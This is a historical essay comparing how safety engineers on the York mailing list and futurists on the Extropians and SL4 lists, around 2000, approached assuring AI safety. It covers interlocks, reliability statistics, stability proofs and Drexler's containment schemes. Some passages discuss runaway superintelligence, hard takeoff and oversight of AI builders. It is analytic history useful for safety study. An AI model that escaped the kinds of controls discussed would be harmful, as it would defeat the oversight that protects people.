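# How Early Futurists and Safety Engineers Disagreed About Whether AI Needed New Safety Methods

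## The two groups and what each meant by safety

In 2000 two groups that hardly ever spoke to each other were asking, on separate mailing lists, how anyone could trust an intelligent machine. What people now call AI safety has roots in both. One group practised safety engineering, the discipline of finding the ways a system could cause harm and showing that the risk is acceptably low. Its members worked on software for aircraft, railways and industrial plant, and that autumn they debated "Intelligent Systems" on a list the University of York ran in England. The other group were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits. On two lists named Extropians and SL4, they discussed machines far more intelligent than any person and microscopic machines that could copy themselves. In each group, some members doubted that existing engineering methods would work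 for the machines they had in mind, while others would rather rely on those methods or leave the machines unbuilt.

### The engineers

Safety engineering emerged as a discipline during the 1970s and 1980s, according to EEJournal (2017), a trade magazine for electronics engineers. In Britain its practitioners had a professional network, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which brought together engineers, academics, regulators and suppliers of software tools. Two government bodies, the Department of Trade and Industry and the Science and Engineering Research Council, sponsored the club, which says it first met in July 1991. Members could publish in its newsletter and speak at its annual symposium.

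The York mailing list was the informal counterpart. Peter Ladkin, in *State of Things* (2022), dated its start to 19 May 1995 and remembered long arguments about IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of equipment with digital components. In 2012 York moved its mail to Google, which many members' employers did not allow them to use, so Ladkin's group at Bielefeld University in Germany set up a successor. Ladkin proposed closing that list at the end of 2022. He observed that by then even machine learning in road vehicles had not started much debate there.

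The 2000 debate ran from about 29 September to 2 October. Its best record is *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, a long reply by Chris Harper, then a doctoral researcher at the University of the West of England. Harper named eight people whose messages he was answering: Nancy Leveson, Bev Littlewood, Peter Ladkin, Martyn Thomas, Ken Frith, Mike Ellims, Joseph Ambrosio and James Bret Michael. They were engineers and computer scientists, some eminent. Leveson, at MIT, had led work on specifying the system that warns airliners of an impending collision. Littlewood was an authority on the statistics of software failure. Ladkin, whose RVS group was at Bielefeld, studied accidents and wrote a book with Karsten Loer on Why-Because Analysis, a formal method for analysing the causes of an incident.

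All of them worked in fields where someone else could refuse to approve their work. An airliner cannot carry passengers until an airworthiness authority accepts it. Professional societies had codes of practice, which were backed by the courts. Ladkin told the York list that a customer who could find no safety analyst for a project would have to give it up or "face jail".

### A factory press

A factory press is enough to explain the engineers' vocabulary. A motor drives a heavy ram down onto a sheet of metal, and between strokes an operator reaches under the ram to load the next sheet. A hinged guard covers the opening. A switch detects whether the guard is shut, and a small computer releases the ram only when it is.

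A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. In a press, for example, a ram that is free to fall while the guard is open is a hazard, even when the operator is away and nobody gets hurt. Engineers start from the hazard and work back to the failures that could cause it.

One such failure is a worn switch. Wear is a random fault, a physical failure whose rate engineers can estimate statistically. If a manufacturer has run thousands of these switches and seen one dangerous failure for every 100,000 hours of use, that is the failure rate. But if a programmer forgot that an operator might open the guard halfway through a stroke, the result is a systematic fault, an error of specification or design. This fault is present in every copy of the press from the first day and is triggered whenever the right conditions occur. Replacing the computer with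 a new one of the same model will not remove it.

Redundancy, which means fitting more parts than the job strictly needs, works well against wear. If each of two switches has one chance in 100,000 of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. Coolant that corrodes both switches would make their failures no longer independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw defeats several supposedly independent parts. Similarly, a second computer doesn't protect against the programmer's oversight if it runs the same program.

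An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the controller commands. On the press, it could be a contact in the guard's hinge that cuts the motor's power and applies a brake when the guard opens. An engineer who trusts the interlock doesn't need to know much about the computer, which is why people on the York list brought up interlocks as soon as they began discussing controllers that nobody fully understood.

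Engineers can check the program itself with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a design or program satisfies its specification. If the specification forbids releasing the ram while the guard input reads "open", a proof can show that the program obeys for every possible sequence of inputs, far more than any test could cover. The proof doesn't show whether the input is true. Formal methods teach, in Harper's phrase, "how to define a system, not what system to define", so the proof also doesn't show whether the specification should have mentioned the gap at the back of the machine, which is just wide enough for a hand.

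The maker finally assembles the hazard list, the switch data, the proof and the interlock tests into a safety case. EEJournal's *Safety and Aristotle* defined a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters because a press that is safe among trained staff may not be safe in a school. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the system meets stated safety requirements. Railway and nuclear operators need a safety case before a system enters service. Preparing one can become a formality. After a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft exploded in flight, a public inquiry found that people had produced its safety case by ticking boxes.

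For large aircraft, certification comes with a number, and Harper explained how European regulators had justified it. Large aircraft worldwide had roughly one fatal accident per million flying hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. The regulators supposed that a new type might have a hundred different system failures capable of causing such an accident, and divided the allowance among them:

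(10⁻⁶ × 10%) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour

If each of those failures happens less than once in a billion flying hours, the new aircraft type should be no more dangerous than those already in service. Safety in this sense is relative to a known accident record and allows for some deaths.

Even when no AI was involved, the engineers were less certain than this arithmetic suggests. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by "safety integrity level", with level 4 the most demanding. Around 2009 someone asked the York list for real examples of level 4 systems, and EEJournal reported that the members failed to agree on any. One member took level 4 to imply about ten thousand years of continuous operation without a dangerous failure, and could not see how a professional engineer could believe that about a system that had just left development.

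### The futurists

The Extropians list began in 1991 as the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. The members listed in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* include the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Eric Drexler, whose books had made nanotechnology famous. The list had technical talent, but its members wrote mostly for one another, in messages and on personal web pages, and no authority had to approve what they proposed.

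Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then about twenty, found the list too idle. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he reported three recurring complaints about it: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He set up a restricted list for people with "time, brains, influence, or money", adding that the supply of brains already exceeded the supply of money. Its aim was to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". In a 2001 message, Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of human predictions. The new list's charter excluded discussion of ethics, apart from brief mentions.

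The SL4 list followed. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The initials stand for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's grade for the most startling ideas about future technology. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls that the list spent much of its time on whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The list was closely tied to the Extropy Institute. Their chat rooms ran on the same machine and, according to the SL4 site, had considerable overlap in users.

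The futurists had two institutes. Drexler and Christine Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, and in 2000 it published safety guidelines for nanotechnology developers. Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, after Yudkowsky had called for such a body in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). It set out to build advanced AI itself, with what Yudkowsky called Friendliness designed in. Sympathisers funded the institute, and its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), included an item on a challenge grant, the names of the spring's donors and a list of openings for volunteers.

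An Extropians thread called "Eugene's nuclear threat" shows how differently the futurists thought about oversight. Eugene Leitl, a list member in Munich, had written that he would bomb any laboratory that posed a convincing threat to humanity. Yudkowsky (2000) answered that an AI of this kind would be a one-time engineering decision, and that the best course was "to trust the engineer who makes it". He thought voting and laws suited situations that recur. Hanson then reminded him that a week earlier he had doubted whether the "Earthweb", a name for humanity solving problems collectively over computer networks, would be benevolent all of the time. Yudkowsky granted that engineers, like the Earthweb, are benevolent only most of the time. In these messages, neither Leitl nor Yudkowsky proposed an independent body that would examine the evidence and could withhold permission, though every engineer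 on the York list worked under that arrangement.

Yudkowsky did have an idea of what would count as evidence. A few days later, in another message to Leitl (2000), he said that before the decisive attempt his team would already have watched how the AI's goals behaved, including through at least one change of philosophy or architecture that the AI made unaided. This resembles an acceptance test, though the programmers who had built the AI would also judge whether it had passed.

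### What the futurists were afraid of

The futurists had in mind what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform about as well as people across most intellectual tasks. That label became common only later. In 2000 they wrote "AI", "seed AI" for a program meant to grow by improving itself, or "SI" for the superintelligence it would become.

The futurists expected the growth to come from recursive self-improvement. A program as capable as its programmers would write a better version of itself, that version would find improvements its predecessor had missed, and so on. If each round were quicker than the last, the program could go from human level to far beyond it in a very short time, which later writers call a hard takeoff. In August 1999 Yudkowsky, replying to Leitl, described a scenario he hoped for, involving seed AI code, a planetary computer network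 and a badly secured laboratory at the nanotechnology company Zyvex. He expected it to be over "before anyone has time to panic".

In the list's "nuclear threat" thread, Finney (2000) doubted this mechanism. He argued that the loop could not start until people had built something close to human intelligence on their own, which decades of work had failed to do. Even then, he questioned whether a mind with an IQ of 100 would contribute much to such a complex project. Each smarter brain would also be more complex, and if complexity grew faster than intelligence, each version would have more trouble improving itself than the last, and the climb would "fizzle out". Finney's objection depends on these two growth rates, which nobody had measured in 2000.

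Molecular nanotechnology referred to proposed machines that would build products atom by atom, possibly including copies of themselves. People feared an accident called "grey goo", in which self-copying machines would escape control and consume everything they could use as material. Such worries reached the general public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to human survival in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*.

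In a message of 1 October 2000, Leitl proposed settling people in self-sustaining habitats away from Earth so that one accident could not kill everybody. This is redundancy in the engineers' sense. He thought the habitats would protect humanity well against grey goo and engineered disease but leave it vulnerable to a superintelligence, which could presumably follow people wherever they went. He therefore considered runaway AI "worse than the grey goo scenario". An airworthiness authority could ask whether a new aircraft added to an existing accident rate, but human extinction has no such rate because it can happen only once.

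### How much contact there was

There is very little record of direct contact between the two groups in these years. None of Harper's eight correspondents appears on the roll of well-known Extropians, and neither does Neil Hudson, a ninth engineer whom Harper credits with some of the advice given in the debate. Harper's list of eight may be incomplete, since it omits Hudson and Harper said he was leaving aside any other contributions. A transhumanist may therefore have posted without being mentioned in his essay. Members of each group could also have read the other's mailing list without posting, and Extropians subscribers had agreed to keep their list's early years private.

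The two groups raised closely related questions at about the same time, but in separate conversations. On 18 September 2000, in a forwarded message titled *Earthweb from transadmin*, Leitl (2000) asked Yudkowsky how he could guarantee that an AI would keep to its constraints while it grew by many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky sent his message about trusting the engineer on 29 September, at about the time Frith opened the York debate by asking his fellow engineers how to give assurance for a system that goes on changing itself as it learns. The York thread was largely about self-driving cars.

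The futurists came closest to the engineers' subject in a short exchange in an Extropians thread about James Bailey's book *After Thought*. On 31 January, Stirling Westrup (2000) wrote that he was "fairly down on" neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, because nobody could certify that a network's solution was stable or accurate. "All you can do is statistics, proof is not possible." He saw some hope in recent work on translating networks into a logical programming language, where people might check them. Anders Sandberg (2000), who was working with neural networks, replied the next day. He agreed that a strong theorem helps one sleep, but said that a lot is possible without one and that he had to rely on experiments in his own research. He added that he would not want to fly in an aeroplane under a neural network's control "unless the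 statistics was *very* good".

Both men were list members talking to each other, and Westrup used "certify" to mean prove, where an engineer would have meant that an authority had accepted a whole body of evidence. Still, they had found a real difficulty. Sandberg put no figure on "very good", but the regulators' figure was one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. A test programme would need about a billion hours without such a failure before the statistics alone could support that claim, which is more than 100,000 years for a single aircraft flying day and night.

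## Safety engineers who would isolate AI, refuse it or seek a new theory for it

Ken Frith was advising clients of a company called Vega, several of whom wanted machine intelligence in safety-related systems. Some wanted knowledge-based systems, which apply rules collected from human experts, and others wanted neural networks. Frith had usually told them not to do it, at least for safety-critical functions. He opened the York debate because that answer was no longer working. By September 2000, customers were pleading for the extra functions and wanted usefulness to come before safety.

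Frith (spelled Firth in a transcription that resurfaced in 2013) saw two ways to assure the safety of a system that keeps changing itself, and he trusted neither. The thought of applying formal proofs to it left him "cold". The other was black-box testing, in which engineers check a system's outputs for given inputs without looking inside. But the results apply only to the version tested, and a learning system soon changes. He also feared that if the safety community kept ignoring the problem, users would disregard the community and go ahead anyway. He suggested, with question marks, that this had already happened with US naval combat systems and commercial operating systems.

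### Remove the AI, fence it in or withdraw

Frith, Neil Hudson, Mike Ellims and Peter Ladkin put together an answer. Harper condensed it into three steps for anyone who had to build AI into a system in October 2000.

The first step is to redesign the system so it does not need the AI. Suppose the maker of the factory press wants a neural network to detect the operator's hands with a camera. An engineer would ask whether a row of light beams across the opening, wired to stop the ram when a hand breaks one, would work just as well.

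If the customer insists on the AI, the second step is to analyse the hazards of the whole system and then isolate the AI or interlock it with components that contain no AI. Ellims reasoned that embedded AI software creates a hazard only when it interacts with the outside world, so engineers should study what its errors do to the whole system. They then don't need to understand the network on the press, provided that the contact in the guard's hinge cuts the power whatever the network does.

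Bev Littlewood, who was on the thread, and the computer scientist John Rushby later worked out how much safety such an arrangement can buy. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook-style account of their method, describes a complex channel that does the normal work and a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults at all. The second channel's main job is to bring the system to a safe state when the first fails. Suppose tests support a figure of one in a thousand for a dangerous failure of the complex channel, and an assessor puts the chance that the simple channel has any flaw at one in a thousand too. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. The assessor must then add an allowance for a common cause that defeats both channels, and the British nuclear industry does not let anyone claim less than one in 100,000 for that:

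10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The second step is attractive because engineers can find evidence for each of these modest figures. But the calculation holds only if the system has a state that is guaranteed to be safe and an infallible way of detecting that the complex channel has failed. A press has a safe state because it can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car on a busy motorway can stop safely only some of the time.

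The third step is for systems of that kind. If there is no reasonable way to interlock or protect the AI, the engineer should withdraw from the project, and should cite professional codes of practice if the customer sues for breach of contract.

Ladkin read the British Computer Society's code as allowing engineers to refuse a contract that asks for the impossible, and as obliging them to say that nobody can do it at the current state of the art. On this reading, an engineer who stays and signs a safety analysis breaks the profession's rules.

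Ladkin thought it plain that nobody knew how to show that AI was safe, and his argument did not require him to show that it was dangerous. No one had found a way of checking a system's "intelligence" that came anywhere near what specialists in formal methods mean by verification. His argument also asks little of each engineer, who loses a contract but leaves the legal risk with the customer. A customwhom one analyst turns away will try another, but the same code binds the other analysts too, so Ladkin bluntly gave the customer a choice between giving up and going to jail.

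### Why longer testing would not help

A customer might reply that the system could run until its record showed it was reliable. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had already calculated how long that would take. Their argument had been in print for seven years, but Harper quotes nothing from Littlewood's messages, so it is unclear whether Littlewood repeated it on the list.

The simplest version assumes that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, λ per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the rate is below some limit, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system at the limit would have had only a 1% chance of completing it:

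e^(−λt) = 0.01, so λ = ln(100) ÷ t ≈ 4.6 ÷ t

For a limit of one failure per billion hours, t is about 4.6 billion hours, or 525 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft. One billion hours would give only about 63% confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, they should put the chance that it survives a further t hours at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a billion hours without failure give only an even chance of a billion more. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion can be more confident, but most of that confidence has to come from the prior opinion. Someone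 who can test for only a thousand hours and wants even odds that the program will last a million hours must essentially have believed that it would before the test began.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center used a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester with one copy of such a system should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for its first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

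Some hoped that engineers could test less by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures, and fixing each one improves reliability only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

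Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, two that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in ten billion hours, as rarely as the press's two switches. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a team could test them for a hundred years and most likely never see it happen. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could check the assumption of independence without the testing it was meant to avoid.

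All these calculations assume that the program stays the same. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* adds that the pattern of use must match the intended one exactly, and that whoever is counting must detect every failure. Frith's clients could not easily meet any of these conditions. Each time a system learns something in service, it becomes in effect an updated version, and the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero. Its failures may also be hard to recognise. Rushby (1988) told NASA in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* that AI software generally had no written requirements, so almost any output could look reasonable at the time. A wrong diagnosis might be discovered only at autopsy, or when a mechanic took the engine apart.

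The testing argument is awkward for the engineers who would refuse AI, because it applies equally to ordinary software. The standard for airliner software set no numerical target for programming errors, because its writers had no method they trusted to measure them. It gave guidance on good practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance needed. Harper raised the same difficulty in a footnote. Some autopilot functions already generated commands on their own initiative, which is one definition of an intelligent system. He asked what it implied about the safety cases for aircraft already flying if nobody could certify intelligent systems.

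The refusers must therefore also assume that ordinary software comes with other evidence that AI lacks. An ordinary program has a specification, reviewers can read its design, and its makers can keep it close to earlier designs that have worked. Littlewood and Strigini granted that such evidence raises confidence, but not enough to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. There is much less of this evidence for a neural network that keeps learning. But the difference is one of degree, and engineers who had accepted ordinary software on imperfect evidence could not reject AI merely because its evidence was imperfect too.

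Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but confidence in the results then depended on whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also complained that readers had wrongly said they claimed a fixed limit on what anyone could show about software. They thought the limit would vary with the system and the evidence.

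### The science that Harper found missing

Harper repeated the three steps and told his readers to keep them firmly in mind. He wrote that his own ideas were only for research and for applications at least ten years from service. But he did not think the engineers had explained why their methods failed on AI, and he believed the explanation pointed to a remedy.

Harper divided the knowledge behind any engineered system into two kinds. "Design science", which includes formal methods, is the knowledge of how to write a design down and turn it into a working program without introducing errors. "Natural science" is the knowledge of how the relevant part of the world behaves, and therefore of which behaviour would be safe. He apologised for both names and invited better ones.

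Harper took an example from a paper by Nancy Leveson and her colleagues on the airliner collision-warning system. One section modelled how aircraft avoid each other and what the system would need to do, which is natural science. The next presented a language for writing the specification, which is design science. He counted about five pages on the first and twenty on the second. He called this a crude measure, but he thought it reflected the whole field's priorities.

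For most safety-critical systems, the natural science is control theory, the mathematics of how a machine responds to commands and disturbances. Engineers had relied on it for so long that they hardly noticed it as a separate part of their methods, but AI had nothing comparable. Harper argued that people judge intelligence by how a system behaves in its surroundings, and that checking one description of a program against another cannot settle whether that behaviour is safe.

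Harper also thought that formal methods had set "a false standard". A proof that a program matches its specification holds permanently for that version. A theory about the world can never be proved in that way, and Harper, following the philosopher Karl Popper, held that it can only survive attempts to refute it. Engineers already rely on such theories, since airliners' flight-control programs use Newton's mechanics, which physicists know to be less complete than Einstein's. He therefore asked the safety community to discuss how many serious attempts at refutation a theory of behaviour should survive before engineers could build on it.

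This is a fair answer to Frith's dread of formal proofs, which Harper thought neither possible nor necessary for that part of the problem, but a weaker one to the testing problem. Newton's mechanics has survived centuries of use, and engineers know roughly where it stops working. A theory of machine behaviour would be new, and Harper proposed no figure for how much testing would be enough. He treated this as a question of judging theories rather than measuring failure rates. An airworthiness authority would still want those rates, which he accepted were both necessary and hard to obtain.

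### Simple layers with proofs of stability

Harper had a candidate for the missing science. He thought the older approach to robotics, in which a machine builds a complete internal model of its surroundings and then plans its actions, was the wrong basis for machines that move among people. Outdoors, early robots of this kind either stood still while they revised their models or acted on outdated ones and ran into things.

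Harper preferred the "subsumption architecture" that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in the 1980s. A designer divides the robot's work into whole tasks, such as avoiding obstacles or returning to base, and gives each task its own small module. Each module receives the sensor signals it needs and reacts to them directly. The modules run side by side without exchanging messages. When two modules send commands to the same motor, the one in the higher layer overrides the one below, which otherwise runs undisturbed. Jonathan Connell had built a robot this way that wandered around an ordinary office, collecting empty drink cans and avoiding people. Harper expected such modules to be easier to analyse because each was simple and they interacted so little.

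He wanted a mathematical guarantee for each module, so he turned to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's work on stability. Lyapunov's method is to find a quantity V that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes V fall at every moment, the system has to move towards the desired state, just as a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy and settles at the bottom.

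As a small illustration, let x be the distance that a robot has strayed from a painted line, and suppose that a module steers so that dx/dt = −kx, where k is a positive number. Take V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x × (−kx) = −2kx²

which is negative whenever the robot is off the line. The proof covers every starting distance at once, so nobody has to test them one by one. Engineers normally apply this analysis to a controller that already exists. Harper's method reversed the order: the designer chooses V first and derives the module's behaviour from it.

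A mechanical engineer can test a part under more stress than it will meet in service and conclude that it will cope with less. Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out that this inference doesn't work for software, because a tiny change of input can send a program down a different branch. A stability proof is appealing because it would restore some of that ability to generalise, by establishing how the system behaves over a whole region of conditions. The guarantee holds only while outside disturbances stay within certain bounds, and Harper acknowledged that they might not.

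In 2000 the method was at an early stage. Harper had simulated a cart that balances a pole and was completing a physical version. He planned to move on to mobile robots and then perhaps model helicopters. He also had to explain how separate modules would produce safe behaviour overall, since an override can switch control between them at any moment, and switching between two stable controllers can make a machine unstable. He proposed making the higher layers responsible for longer distances and times. He wrote that the work was "far from complete" and that industrial use might be ten years away.

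The method Harper described also did not fit Frith's question, which was about systems that learn continuously. The method fixes each module's response when the designer derives it. Harper noted that most researchers in his field had given up Connell's line of work in favor of machine learning, a decision he did not completely agree with. If they were right, his proofs would apply to a kind of machine that few people would build.

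### Guaranteeing the worst behaviour

Rushby had taken a different approach twelve years earlier, in the NASA report. He wrote mostly about expert systems, the rule-based programs then in fashion, and did not expect anyone to fully specify expert judgement. He proposed separating the parts of the job that engineers could specify from the part they could not.

"Service requirements" cover things like input formats and processing speed, which engineers can check as they would for any program. "Competency requirements" cover the system's expert judgement. Rushby divided these into desired competency, which is how well the system should perform, often compared with human experts, and minimum competency, which is the worst performance allowed.

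Rushby's example was a program from his own institute, SRI International, that planned how to load an army division's tanks and helicopters onto transport aircraft. The best loading plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. But if the crew are to drop heavy equipment by parachute, the aircraft must stay balanced the whole time they are moving the load and pushing it out. This minimum requirement is precise, and a second, ordinary program can check any plan against it by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage. Rushby suspected that whether people used AI for serious work would depend on guarantees like this about how badly a system could perform.

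The checking program is close to an interlock, and an engineer can likewise trust it without understanding the planner. It works because balance is much easier to check than to plan for. A driverless car has an equally clear minimum requirement, that it must not hit a pedestrian, but a checker would need the pedestrians' locations, and finding them is a large part of what the AI is for.

Rushby was critical of the AI of his day and recommended that NASA abandon rule-based systems with no causal model behind them, at least for critical applications. He also concluded that the software with the most stringent requirements should show the least "AI-like" behaviour, which is close to the first of the York steps. Harper cited Rushby's report, but only as a warning about what happens when an expert system's requirements are poor.

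Some years after Rushby's report, and after the York debate, two researchers at the University of York extended this kind of thinking to neural networks. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, observed that much research claimed to make networks suitable for critical work but only improved their performance on test data. A certifier would need an argument about how the network behaves. They set out four claims that such an argument should establish:

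- the network has learned the intended function, or a safe part of it;
- its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that new learning does not spoil what it did correctly before;
- it copes with faulty inputs;
- it does not produce hazardous outputs.

For the last claim, Kurd and Kelly suggested monitors or bounds on the output, which serve the same purpose as the interlock. The first claim, that the network has learned the right function, is the hardest to show. Engineers have to look inside the network, but a typical network spreads its function across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in a way that nobody can read. They also need to know what the right function is, which requires the science that Harper said was missing. Kurd and Kelly offered the criteria as a benchmark and did not present a network that met them.

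They did mention a practical compromise, which is to let a network learn during development but not once it is in service. Engineers can then analyse and test a network that no longer changes, and start counting its failure-free hours. But the network can no longer adapt to changing surroundings, and that ability may have been why the customer wanted it. Kurd and Kelly acknowledged this drawback and warned that too many constraints could ruin a network's performance.

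### Whether refusal could hold

Ladkin's argument from professional codes holds only if every competent analyst follows the code, a condition he stated himself, and every customer needs an analyst. Engineers do not control either condition. Frith worried about the second. Airliners needed an authority's approval, but commercial operating systems did not.

The history of ordinary software gives Frith some support. Butler and Finelli described an industry that kept extending computers into life-critical work, where caution had once kept them out, without adequately addressing the safety concerns. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini predicted that extreme reliability targets with weak justification would spread to more industries, and by 2011 they reported that this had happened. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ each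 time it was called on. A proposed successor design needed 10⁻⁹, although nobody's ability to check such a figure had improved to match. These customers went through certification rather than ignoring the safety community, and they won approval on evidence that two of its leading statisticians thought inadequate. Ladkin's argument does not cover this possibility.

Safety engineers refused neural networks for longer. Kurd and Kelly found that safety-critical systems typically used them only in advisory roles, if at all, and left the decision to a person, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. That looks like a success for the second York step, but it is less reassuring in light of some folklore Rushby had reported, that people seldom treat such a program as advisory. They either ignore it or rely on it completely, and if they rely on it completely, the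 system is effectively autonomous and the person just carries out its recommendations.

Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to the list that had succeeded York's, recalled that NASA and Boeing had successfully flown an experimental MD-11 airliner with a neural network in its flight controls. The network allowed the pilot to steer by engine thrust alone if the control surfaces failed. Ladkin thought that networks that had finished training could "maybe" be certified, provided that engineers could work out the Lyapunov functions, the tool Harper had chosen. He ruled out certifying networks that went on training in service, because nobody could show the very low failure rate that the airworthiness rules required. He had given the same reply when Frith asked his question eighteen years earlier. Machine learning was in use on the roads by 2022, so the engineers' objections had evidently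 not been enough to keep it out of road vehicles.

Refusal also has a drawback, even where it works. Rushby quoted two writers on expert systems, Green and Keyes, who described a vicious circle: nobody required checks on these systems because nobody knew how to do them, and nobody learned how because nobody required them. If every careful engineer withdraws, the people who stay to build the system are those least likely to break the circle. Olwen Morgan made a similar point to Ladkin in 2018, arguing that engineers would solve the problem only by gaining experience of what can go wrong. "Not at all," Ladkin replied. They could assess the risk of putting a network in a particular place in a system, and if it was unacceptable they could take the network out or reduce the risk by other means. This is largely the York advice again. It applies only to risks that someone can assess, and Frith had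 asked because he did not know how to assess this one.

Littlewood and Strigini described another course, which the York advice had left out. If nobody can show that a system meets an extreme target, the authorities could openly set a less demanding one, at least for the early years of its operation, and treat the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. An engineer could accept a contract with the lower target without breaking Ladkin's code, because the task would no longer be impossible. But the public would have to accept the higher risk knowingly, and a consultant like Frith had no authority to accept it for them.

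## Futurists who relied on established engineering, mostly for nanotechnology

Many futurists trusted established engineering more than Ken Frith did. Eric Drexler had made their case fourteen years before the York debate, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought nanotechnology to a general audience. Drexler warned that self-copying machines could destroy life on Earth, but argued that engineers could make such machines trustworthy with precautions they already understood. He thought much the same precautions would work for AI.

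The danger follows from simple arithmetic. Drexler's "assembler" was a proposed molecular machine that would put other molecules into position, and so build almost anything, including another assembler. He imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, with each copy going on to do the same. Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, so by then a single assembler would have become

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

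The assemblers would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the raw materials lasted. They would not have to be sophisticated to do harm. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's warning that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants.

### Margins, spares and checks

Drexler's first precaution was a wide margin, meaning that an engineer who is unsure how strong a part is can make it much stronger than the job requires. His second was redundancy, which he illustrated with a bridge hung from more cables than it needs. To guard against shared flaws, he added "design diversity", in which parts of different design do the same job, as in software voting. He also wanted thorough testing, and containment for anything too dangerous to test in the open. The engineers on the York list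 would have known all of these methods.

For AI, Drexler started from Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of many simpler parts. If engineers built an AI that way, they could have some parts check the work of others, as in an institution with divided powers, so nobody would have to trust the AI as a whole. Decades later he developed this into a proposal for advanced AI with no unified agent in charge.

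Such a check works if an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with Rushby's cargo planner. Drexler needed this to be true of most of what an advanced AI would do, but he couldn't test it in 1986 because no such AI existed. Dividing a system into parts also doesn't answer Frith's question about systems that keep changing.

### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

To test devices that might escape and multiply, Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, a tiny workspace whose walls would let information through in both directions but keep assemblers and their products inside. A designer outside would send in instructions, the assemblers would build the device, and instruments would send back data on how it behaved. Breaking the laboratory open would destroy its contents. Many people could therefore experiment and make mistakes without releasing anything.

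Designs that proved safe would go to a "limited assembler", a machine built to make only certain products, or in the extreme case just one. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later popular book on nanotechnology, repeats the plan and adds a regulator. Experimental devices would stay confined until they passed an inspection, and then special-purpose machines could mass-produce them cheaply. The main cost might be the designer's royalty. People could get almost any product they wanted without breaking safety rules, which would remove one common reason for breaking them.

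This is the kind of isolation the York engineers recommended, though Drexler applied it to the development of a machine as well as to its use. The plan protects people only while no unrestricted assembler exists outside the sealed laboratory. If one did, someone could design a dangerous device inside the laboratory, take the design out, and build it elsewhere.

### Machines that cannot copy themselves alone

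Drexler's 1986 assembler carried a complete set of plans in its own memory, as a living cell does. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who had turned to nanotechnology, worked out a "broadcast architecture" in which one central computer holds the plans and sends simple instructions, for example as pulses of pressure, to huge numbers of small constructors. The constructors carry out each instruction but don't store the plans, so one that drifts out of range has no instructions to follow and stops.

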